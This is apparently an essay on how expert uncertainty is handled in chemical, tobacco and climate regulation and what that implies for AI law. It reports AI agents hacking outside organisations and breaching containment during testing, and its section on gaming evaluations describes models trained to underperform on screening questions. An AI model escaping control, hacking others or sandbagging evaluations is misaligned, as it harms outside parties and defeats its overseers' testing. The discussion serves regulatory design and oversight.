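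Published definitions of terms such as "very likely" make some exaggeration easy to catch. A lobbyist who describes a "very likely" outcome as merely possible contradicts them, as does a campaigner who calls an "unlikely" outcome probable. But readers easily forget that a "likely" range can leave a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it.

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. They judge separately how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. People who say there is "no consensus" often don't distinguish between the two. New studies may help where evidence is scarce, but they may do little where experts interpret plentiful evidence differently.

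If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors give neither a confidence level nor a probability. Under that rule, an assessment would probably give no number for the chance of human extinction from AI. Lobbyists and campaigners would have less to quote, but legislators would also have no probability to use in their calculations.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. But the IPCC normally publishes only the team's joint judgement, so outsiders cannot see the range of individual estimates behind it, unlike with EPA's twelve experts on fine particles.

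### What governments delete

Before the IPCC publishes a report, government delegates go through its short Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually for a week, until nobody objects to any sentence. The report's authors check each change against the chapters. *Governmental Approval* draws on De Pryck's observation of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022. She finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. But governments can agree to delete the statement.

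In 2014 delegates fought over a graph that showed emissions by countries' income group, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors complained of a summary *by* policymakers instead of one *for* them. Delegates nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice as well. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that delegates became more cooperative after the authors threatened to resign.

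Governments must approve the summary unanimously, so any determined country can try to cherry-pick by deleting true but unwelcome sentences. Rival advocates at a legislative hearing can add facts that the other side left out, but rival governments in an approval session can each remove facts, leaving only what none of them objects to. The full chapters limit the damage because governments accept them as a whole, without line-by-line editing, and anyone can compare the summary with them.

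Governments find it harder to dispute findings they have approved, though they do not always feel bound by them. After approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States said on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference.

### Forty-two years of one estimate

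*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. In 1979 a US committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The committee relied on two main groups of climate models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C, and widened that range by roughly half a degree at each end. The IPCC has charted the estimate's later history.

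| Year | Source | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney committee | 1.5–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| 1990 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C (likely) | 3°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C (likely) | None |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C (likely), 2–5°C (very likely) | 3°C |

In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of the range again, because studies of observed warming had pointed to smaller values. It gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence disagreed. Both decisions are evidence that the panel was not trying to alarm people.

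The 2021 assessment could narrow the range because it combined several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the temperature record and the climates of the distant past. If three independent methods each have an error of about 1°C, their average has an error of about 0.6°C. The gain is smaller if the methods share a mistake. Several of the newest climate models gave values above 5°C. The assessment checked the models against the other evidence instead of simply averaging them, and explained why it gave the hottest ones less weight.

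The lower limit on climate sensitivity is more certain than the upper limit. Skeptical Science's *How sensitive is our climate* notes that a 50% rise in carbon dioxide has already come with more than 1°C of warming. Each doubling has about the same effect, so a 50% rise should produce about 58% of the warming from a doubling, and warming of 1.1°C would imply about 1.9°C per doubling. This is only a rough check, since other gases add warming, air pollution hides some of it, and the oceans delay some of it. Still, it shows why the IPCC was virtually certain that sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C but had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C.

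For decades, opponents of climate policy could truthfully say that scientists had failed to narrow Charney's range. But none of the ranges included zero, so the disagreement was about how much warming to expect and did not support the claim that there would be none.

### Whether consensus hides the extremes

Some scholars think the search for agreement makes the IPCC too cautious. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they value restraint and do not want to look alarmist. Sea level is the best example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range left out any future acceleration of ice-sheet flow into the sea, because no accepted model could calculate it. The report said so, but people who quoted the range often did not mention it. The 2013 report included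 faster ice flow and gave 26 to 82 centimetres for a slightly different period.

An omission like that matters because damage probably grows faster than warming. Suppose damage rises with the cube of climate sensitivity, and sensitivity has a 90% chance of being 3°C and a 10% chance of being 5°C. The 5°C case then accounts for about a third of the expected damage.

Defenders of the IPCC can also point to errors of overstatement. The 2007 report also contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC later withdrew. The first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate over the following decades was closer to 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than the report had assumed. The IPCC did understate what the ice sheets might do, but this is not good evidence of a general bias toward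 understatement.

In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to report the ends of a distribution as well as its middle. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that it could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres. As with chemicals, reporting the extreme separately from the central estimate lets policymakers decide how cautious to be.

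### When uncertainty excuses inaction

Like the Surgeon General's report on smoking, an IPCC report obliges nobody to act. In US climate policy, a duty to act came from the Clean Air Act. The Act requires EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new cars that, in the agency's judgement, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 a group of private organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it had no power to regulate them and that, even if it had the power, using it would be unwise while the science was so uncertain.

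The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority held that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Act, so EPA had to decide whether they endanger the public or reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide. Uncertainty excuses the agency from deciding only if it goes beyond remaining doubts about the details and is so profound that it prevents a reasoned judgement, and the agency then has to say so.

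Under the ruling, disagreement among experts does not by itself justify inaction. An official who wants to wait must state publicly that nobody can yet make a reasoned judgement, and a court can compare that statement with the evidence. The same test would have been awkward for opponents of AI rules who called the science of AI safety too young to support regulation, because a young science may still support a judgement about whether some danger is reasonably likely.

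In dissent, Scalia (2007) objected that the majority accepted only one reason for delay, a limit with no basis in the Act. EPA had also cited negotiations with other countries and its preference for voluntary programmes. Scalia thought, too, that the agency had already said the uncertainty was too great. He had a point about delay, since every regulator has to postpone some decisions. But if any sensible-sounding reason were enough, an agency could keep postponing the decisions it didn't want to make.

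The Court set no deadline. In December 2007 EPA emailed a finding of danger to the White House, where officials declined to open the message. The agency issued the finding two years later, under a new president.

This *endangerment finding* covered six greenhouse gases. EPA relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the government's own climate research programme and the National Research Council, rather than assessing the science from scratch. Companies and several states sued, complaining among other things that the agency had handed its judgement to outsiders. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that complaint, writing that EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" every time it addressed a scientific question. Opponents would have had to discredit assessments that had already answered thousands of objections in public to overturn the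 finding on scientific grounds.

### Five scientists and a repeal

EPA proposed to repeal the finding on 29 July 2025. The same day, the Department of Energy published a draft report by its Climate Working Group. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had personally chosen the group's five members, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that many climate models run too hot and that warming will do less economic damage than people commonly believe. EPA cited the draft in its proposal before the public could comment on it, although Executive Order 14303, issued two months earlier, had called for unbiased peer review.

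*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026), a blog post hostile to the finding, defends the five scientists as among the top people in their field. They have long research records, but so would five scientists picked from the most worried end of the field, and a policymaker could not learn from either group what climate scientists as a whole think.

Congress had already legislated against this kind of selection in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires official advisory groups to have a balanced membership and, in general, to meet in public. Two campaign groups sued in August 2025, and Wright disbanded the working group the next month. A federal district court found that the department had violated the law.

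The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had meanwhile started a rapid review with their own money. In September 2025 their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. The government had not asked for this review, and Republicans in Congress questioned its impartiality. A self-appointed committee answering a proposal deserves some suspicion too, but the Academies chose this committee and reviewed its work under their standing rules.

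When EPA completed its repeal of the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, it mostly avoided the scientific dispute. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a strategy of focusing on the agency's legal powers instead of debating climate science. EPA now holds that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal ended greenhouse gas standards for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as power plants.

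The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling limited the use of doubt but was not enough to save the finding, because an agency that cannot easily cite uncertainty can still claim that it lacks the power to act. The ruling had seemed to settle whether EPA has that power, but EPA hopes that later decisions, which give agencies less freedom to interpret their own powers, have reopened the question.

EPA also argued that regulating vehicles would be futile because it would affect the climate so little. Almost any single source of emissions is tiny beside the world's total, so this argument resembles quoting a risk per year to make it look negligible. In a motion of 29 July 2026, which Menton quotes, challengers said that EPA had based the argument in its proposal on the "cherry-picked" working group's draft, then substituted a new analysis for the final rule that nobody outside the agency had seen.

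The courts have not yet said whether the repeal is lawful:

- Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA* (2026) lists 22 states and several large cities that followed in March.
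- The repeal took effect on 20 April, the date given in National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026).
- Two days later the D.C. Circuit set dates for preliminary motions but none for arguments about the repeal itself, as Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, recounts.
- In mid-August it still had no schedule for those arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

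Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president can restore the finding in 2029. He offers no proof of this, and delay also hurts them, because the repeal is in force while they wait. But their request for a pause shows that supporters of regulation can also find procedural delay useful.

### A price that changed with the president

The *social cost of carbon* is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Economists use models to estimate how much warming the extra ton would cause and how that warming would affect health, farming and property over the next few centuries. They then convert future damage to its present value with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. At a rate *r*, damage of *D* dollars in *t* years is worth *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t* now.

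The choice of discount rate matters a great deal over a century. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2% and $1.15 at 7%. Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, suggests that over such long periods some discount rate can justify almost any answer. The economist Nicholas Stern, who urged rapid cuts in emissions, used a rate of about 1.4%, while William Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start, used about 4.5% for the long run. The same $1,000 of damage is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $12 at Nordhaus's.

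The official US figures below are for a ton emitted in about 2020. The dollars are of slightly different years.

| Period | Official figure | Main discount rate | Whose damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Obama administration | About $50 | 3% | The world's |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | The United States' |
| Biden administration, from 2021 | $51 | 3% | The world's |
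| Biden administration, EPA in 2023 | $190 | 2% | The world's |
| Second Trump administration | None | None | Nobody's |

Counting only damage within the United States cut the estimated social cost of carbon by a factor of about seven, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it by a factor of about seven again. The rise to $190 partly reflected newer research on damage, but the discount rate also mattered. EPA's 2023 report gave $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

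Officials could defend each of these choices. White House guidance from 2003 recommended using discount rates of both 3% and 7%, the higher of which is roughly what private investment earns before tax. It also told agencies to focus on effects within the country. The first Trump administration could say it was following this guidance, and critics had already complained that Obama's officials left out the 7% rate. Supporters of a global figure reply that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. If a ton did $50 of damage, split equally among ten countries, and each country counted only its own share, each would value the damage at $5 and permit far too much pollution.

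Whether the estimated cost of carbon rose or fell, an administration's choices about the discount rate and whether to count damages abroad moved the estimate towards the policy it already wanted. This pattern indicates that the choices were strategic. Nobody had to misreport a scientific finding, and few members of the public would have noticed a change in the discount rate.

Courts were only an occasional check. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the government had counted only domestic damage. But Congress had never fixed a method. The working group that produced the Obama figures existed by presidential authority, so Trump could disband it in 2017, Biden could restore it in 2021, and Trump could disband it again on his first day in office in 2025. That May the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on greenhouse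 gas damage unless a law plainly required it. As with fine particles, leaving out the price counts the damage as zero, though none of the three previous administrations had estimated it at zero.

### Averaging the values or the rates

Suppose a government cannot decide between experts who recommend a discount rate of 2% and experts who recommend 7%. At 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $138 today, and at 7% it is worth $1.15. If each rate is equally likely to be right, the expected value is the average, about $70. A single rate of 2.7% would give the same value, while the obvious compromise of 4.5% would give $12.

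| Years until $1,000 of damage | Value at 2% | Value at 7% | Average value | Rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 | $508 | $664 | 4.2% |
| 50 | $372 | $34 | $203 | 3.2% |
| 100 | $138 | $1.15 | $70 | 2.7% |
| 200 | $19 | Under 1 cent | $9.50 | 2.4% |

The implied rate falls with time because the experts who gave a rate of 7% contribute less and less to the average. After 200 years, the average depends almost entirely on the experts who gave 2%.

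Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this to real disagreement. He asked economists with doctorates which interest rate governments should use for climate projects, and 2,160 replied. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a mean (*μ*) of about 4% and a standard deviation (*σ*) of about 2.9 percentage points. He fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, under which the rate that applies after *t* years is

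*μ*/(1 + *tσ*²/*μ*).

The combined rate starts at about 4%, falls to about 1.2% after a century, and keeps falling towards zero. At this declining rate, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $122 today, compared with $20 at a constant 4%. The combined rate would decline even if every economist in the survey believed in a constant rate.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the long-run result as "a dictatorship of the patient". That makes the method easy to manipulate. If 99 experts choose a discount rate of 7% and one chooses 0%, the average present value of $1,000 received in 100 years is $11 instead of $1.15, an almost tenfold increase caused by one expert. Using the median rate, which would still be 7%, would prevent this but ignore the possibility that the one expert was right.

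Whether Weitzman's averaging makes sense also depends on what the economists disagreed about. If they differed over how much we owe to future generations, asking more of them would not eliminate the spread, and averaging is at least a reasonable way to give everyone's values some weight. If they were all forecasting the same interest rate and their errors were independent, the average of 2,160 answers would be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points, and the discount rate should stay close to 4%. Gollier's *Gamma discounters are short-termist* raises a more technical objection, that no standard description of what a society wants supports the method in general.

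A later survey, *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018), found much less conflict by asking more than 200 experts which discount rates they would accept as well as which they would recommend. The experts disagreed about methods and exact values, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. AI researchers who give very different probabilities of catastrophe might also accept the same figure as a basis for policy, but the surveys described earlier did not include that question.

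### Rates set in advance

Some governments have published declining discount rates for everyone to use. Britain's Treasury adopted a schedule in 2003 that starts at 3.5% and falls to 3% after 30 years, 2.5% after 75 years and eventually 1%. Under this schedule, £1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about £51 today. Gollier lists France and Norway as also using lower rates for longer periods.

The Treasury's rates may be wrong, but they apply to railways and nuclear waste as well as to carbon. A minister who raised the rate to make climate damage look small would also make a new railway look less worthwhile. This gives some practical protection against choosing a rate to suit one policy, even though the schedule is only official guidance. Britain kept the schedule through several changes of government.

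In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) asked whether the United States should follow Britain and France in using lower discount rates for more distant years. In November 2023 the White House adopted a general rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance in January 2025, before most agencies had much chance to use the new rates.

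## What triggers AI rules today, and what the older rules would add

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York are triggered mostly by how much computing power a developer used to train a model. They do not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can trigger or avoid them by choosing which experts to cite. But crossing the computing threshold mainly obliges companies to study their models and report on them. None of the laws sets a level of danger above which a model must stay off the market.

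| Law | Main trigger | Role of probability estimates | Burden of proof | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | None | On the developer to escape the classification, on the Commission to restrict a model | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Developers assess the risk, but no set number matters | On the state to show that a company broke its duties | The state legislature |
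| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | As in California | As in California | The state legislature |
| Federal law | None in force | None | None | Congress |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, current to July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of word fragments it trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

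The threshold is justified by how advanced a model is, not by how likely it is to do harm. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the most advanced models may bring new risks because they push the state of the art. It acknowledges that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach so many people.

The presumption works like a default assumption about a chemical. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but the Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", so unclear evidence counts against the developer. The article does not say what evidence would be enough, a complaint that critics also made about EPA's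 cancer guidelines.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission needs its own grounds to go further. Article 92 lets its AI Office test a model, appoint outside experts to do so and demand access, including to source code. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may request safeguards under Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before fining a company, the Commission must let it respond to the preliminary findings. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the Commission may also choose not to act on alarming test results.

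The first test of the EU's AI Act came in autumn 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If the duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, they start too late for such accidents.

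*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow up its questions to the companies with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The computing power figure, too, comes from the company unless somebody audits it.

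### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A model can fall under the EU's rules at a tenth of the computing power that California's require.

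The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, the harm must come from a single incident, so harm that builds up over many small incidents doesn't count. The model must also do one of several listed things in that incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

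California's law sets no numerical threshold for a "material" risk. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophic incident at 0.01% has the same duties as one that puts it at 5%, and neither has to hold back its model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. The law therefore covers some risks from internal use that the EU's rules may not. Companies have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

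The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promises strict limits has more ways to break the law than one that promises little. Publication may offset this disadvantage if customers and journalists compare the frameworks, but the law sets no minimum standard for their limits.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Applying that ban would have required someone to judge how large the risk was and how much was unreasonable, so lawyers on both sides would have sought experts. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the proposal covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that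 would exclude a catastrophe that experts gave a 5% chance, though lawyers often use "probable" to mean foreseeable.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought its definitions close to California's and dropped the ban on deployment, which was the part that depended most on expert judgement and the only part that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

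### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. Uuk attributes their win partly to voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Any bill the new Congress passes will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. This would produce more independent evidence than SB 53, because the government would see test results that a company had not selected.

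Other federal efforts have aimed at *preemption*, which means overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court or Congress overrides it. Preemption without a federal replacement would remove California's trigger without creating the single national rule that people can reasonably prefer to fifty different ones. Congress did provide a replacement when it overrode the states on cigarette warnings in 1965, though the warning it required was weak.

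### Panels that summarise expert opinion

Three official bodies now assess AI risk, but only the EU's scientific panel has a formal role in enforcing a law. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses members for their expertise, with at most three from any country. Members must publish their interests, and they cannot have a job or contract with an AI developer that might affect their independence. The regulation requires every member to be impartial, but it has no equivalent bar on people who work for groups that campaign for stricter rules.

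Under *Article 90*, the panel has been able since August 2026 to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full panel. If each member votes for an alert whenever their estimate of the risk exceeds some level, the alert goes out only if more than half of the estimates exceed it. The vote therefore works much like a median, so a few members with extreme estimates cannot force an alert, and even 30 worried members are too few to send one on a full panel.

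A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for a company's documents. A lower threshold makes sense here because a mistaken request does much less harm than a mistaken restriction. The AI Office can still refuse the request. An alert can lead to the designation of a model and so to further duties for its developer, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office can also close an alert without acting.

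The regulation requires the panel to publish its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but not its vote counts or the minority's reasons. Publishing these would take almost no effort and would let a legislator see whether an alert had failed by one vote or by thirty. So far the panel has mainly helped with investigations. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, including one about every instance in which a model had breached containment.

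The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominated an advisory panel, but independent researchers write the text and control its content. They describe the main disagreements without saying how many of them hold each view, and recommend no particular policies.

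The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The founding resolution covers the selection of members in much more detail than the recording of their dissent. Reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so even a grave warning creates no legal duty for governments to respond, as with the Surgeon General's report in 1964.

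Bengio also sits on the EU panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he told the council in September 2026 that developers of the most advanced AI should need licences. This gives opponents an easy way to call the report he chairs partisan, though it doesn't make the report unreliable. In 1962 Luther Terry avoided the charge of partisanship by rejecting anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The same rule would now exclude many of the best-known people in AI, so publishing their interests and including dissenters is probably more practical. When two bodies with overlapping members reach the same conclusion, policymakers should be careful not to count it as two independent opinions.

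### Proposals for producing more evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, acknowledges that experts disagree about how probable severe harms are, but argues that the state needs an approach to them anyway. It counts modelling, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Rishi Bommasani, who in 2024 had helped ask for a "high evidentiary standard", was one of its two lead writers. There is no contradiction, because the report mostly recommends measures that would produce evidence:

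- public disclosure of how companies develop and test their models
- assessments by outsiders, with legal protection for people who do them
- protection for whistleblowers
- a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to change both the measure a threshold uses and its numerical value. SB 53 adopted much of this advice, but it doesn't require outside testing. Only the legislature can change the threshold, though a state agency may recommend changes each year.

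*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes 15 measures that would not require anyone to agree about which risks matter most:

- *Institutions.* Governments set up institutes to study AI risks.
- *Documentation.* Developers register their models, describe their intended behaviour, assess their risks, have outsiders assess them too, and explain how they will reduce those risks. They also report on monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
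- *Accountability.* The public can read edited versions of these documents, and courts can compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- *Other practices.* Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

In February 2025 Casper and his co-authors compared six countries and the EU. The EU had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five. The United States had only a government institute and stalled proposals on registration and computing power. None of the seven fully required outside assessments, and none let courts compare companies' documents. Allowing that comparison could help with the weakness in SB 53, because a company with a vague framework would have to explain in court why its competitors had promised more.

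Casper and colleagues also defend computing thresholds. They argue that until governments can evaluate AI systems well, computing power or cost may be the only workable measure, and that a mistake would lead only to some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is persuasive for registration, but they accept that rules restricting what companies may release need a more careful weighing of costs and benefits, which a computing threshold cannot provide.

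### How AI rules compare with the older ones

AI rules already have an observable trigger, and the EU's also have a default assumption. AI rules are weakest at showing the full range of expert opinion and at connecting a finding to an action.

| Protective feature | Chemicals | Tobacco | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method fixed before the answers are known | Mostly, in EPA's guidelines | Partly: the 1964 committee stated its criteria, but FDA left its scale for flavours undefined | For the IPCC's vocabulary, but not for the US price of carbon | For the vote on an EU alert, but not for how much risk is too much |
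| Full range of expert answers published | Once, for fine particles | No | No, though reviewers' comments are public | No |
| Default assumption while evidence is unclear | Yes, usually a cautious one | For new products only | No: EPA had to find a danger before it could act | In the EU for large models, but not in the two states |
| Observable trigger | Tonnage, or listing by another authority | An application to sell a new product | No: EPA's own judgement | Computing power |
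| Review with power to enforce | Courts, with long delays | Courts, sometimes decades late | Courts, occasionally | Courts, but almost untested |

### A default for hazardous capabilities

The most useful thing to borrow is probably the approach EPA takes when data are missing, which is to assume a hazard and let the manufacturer pay for evidence that removes the assumption. A law could apply it to models that might help people make biological weapons:

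1. *Screening.* Developers give the regulator access to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations before they release it. Evaluators ask it 200 unpublished questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. If it outscores the typical working virologist, the law treats it as hazardous.
2. *Default.* The developer may offer a hazardous model only to vetted users, and may not publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model).
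3. *Departure.* Evaluators recruit people with no laboratory training and give half of them the model and half only a search engine. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills to making a weapon. The restriction ends if the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.
4. *Review.* The regulator decides within 90 days of getting full access. A court can check whether it followed the published procedure, but does not repeat the science.

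The regulator would draw the evaluators by lot from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all developers. Europe already has some of what this would require. The AI Office can appoint independent experts, and it has held a workshop on how to judge their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the workshop.

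Suppose one person in ten succeeds in each group. With 50 people per group, the trial can only rule out an increase of more than about 10 percentage points, so the restriction stays. With 200 per group, it can rule out an increase of more than 4.9 points, so the restriction ends. Chance differences between the groups would still keep a harmless model restricted about half the time with 200 people per group, but only about 20% of the time with 450, so its developer has a good reason to pay for a large trial.

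If the regulator had to prove a danger instead, small trials would favour the developer. Suppose the model doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%. A trial with 50 people per group would miss the increase about 70% of the time, and the model would go on sale. Under the default, the same trial would wrongly clear the model only about 1% of the time.

Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so all ten experts on the legislator's panel could accept it. They would still disagree about the 5-point margin. An expert who feared the worst might want a 1-point margin, but ruling out a 1-point difference would take about 4,900 people per group, even if the two groups did equally well. A requirement that large would make the default close to permanent. The legislature would have to settle the margin openly, before anyone knew which models would pass.

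### How people could game it

A developer could train its model to do badly on the screening questions, or leave virology out of the training data and add it after release. Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving the model extra training in the subject before they test it, and by testing it again after major updates. They also need to test the model in the form people will get, which can include its safeguards if the company keeps control of the model, but not if the weights are public, because anyone can then remove them.

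Developers might also repeat the trial until a model passes. A model that raises the success rate by exactly 5 points has a 5% chance of passing each trial by luck, and so about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14. The regulator would have to register every trial in advance and count them all. The comparison group matters too, as it did with flavoured e-cigarettes. If each new model is compared with the one before it, ten releases that each add 2 points could all pass, although together they raise the success rate from 10% to 30%. The law should therefore require every model to be compared with a search engine without AI.

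People who want fewer models on the market could also manipulate the rule. They could lobby for tasks so easy that any helpful software raises the success rate, or reject each completed trial as unrealistic. A published list of tasks would make both tactics harder. A regulator could also miss its deadline, as the tobacco companies say FDA does. If the restriction lapsed whenever that happened, a developer would gain by withholding information, so it should lapse only if the developer had given full access from the start.

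### Where the comparison breaks down

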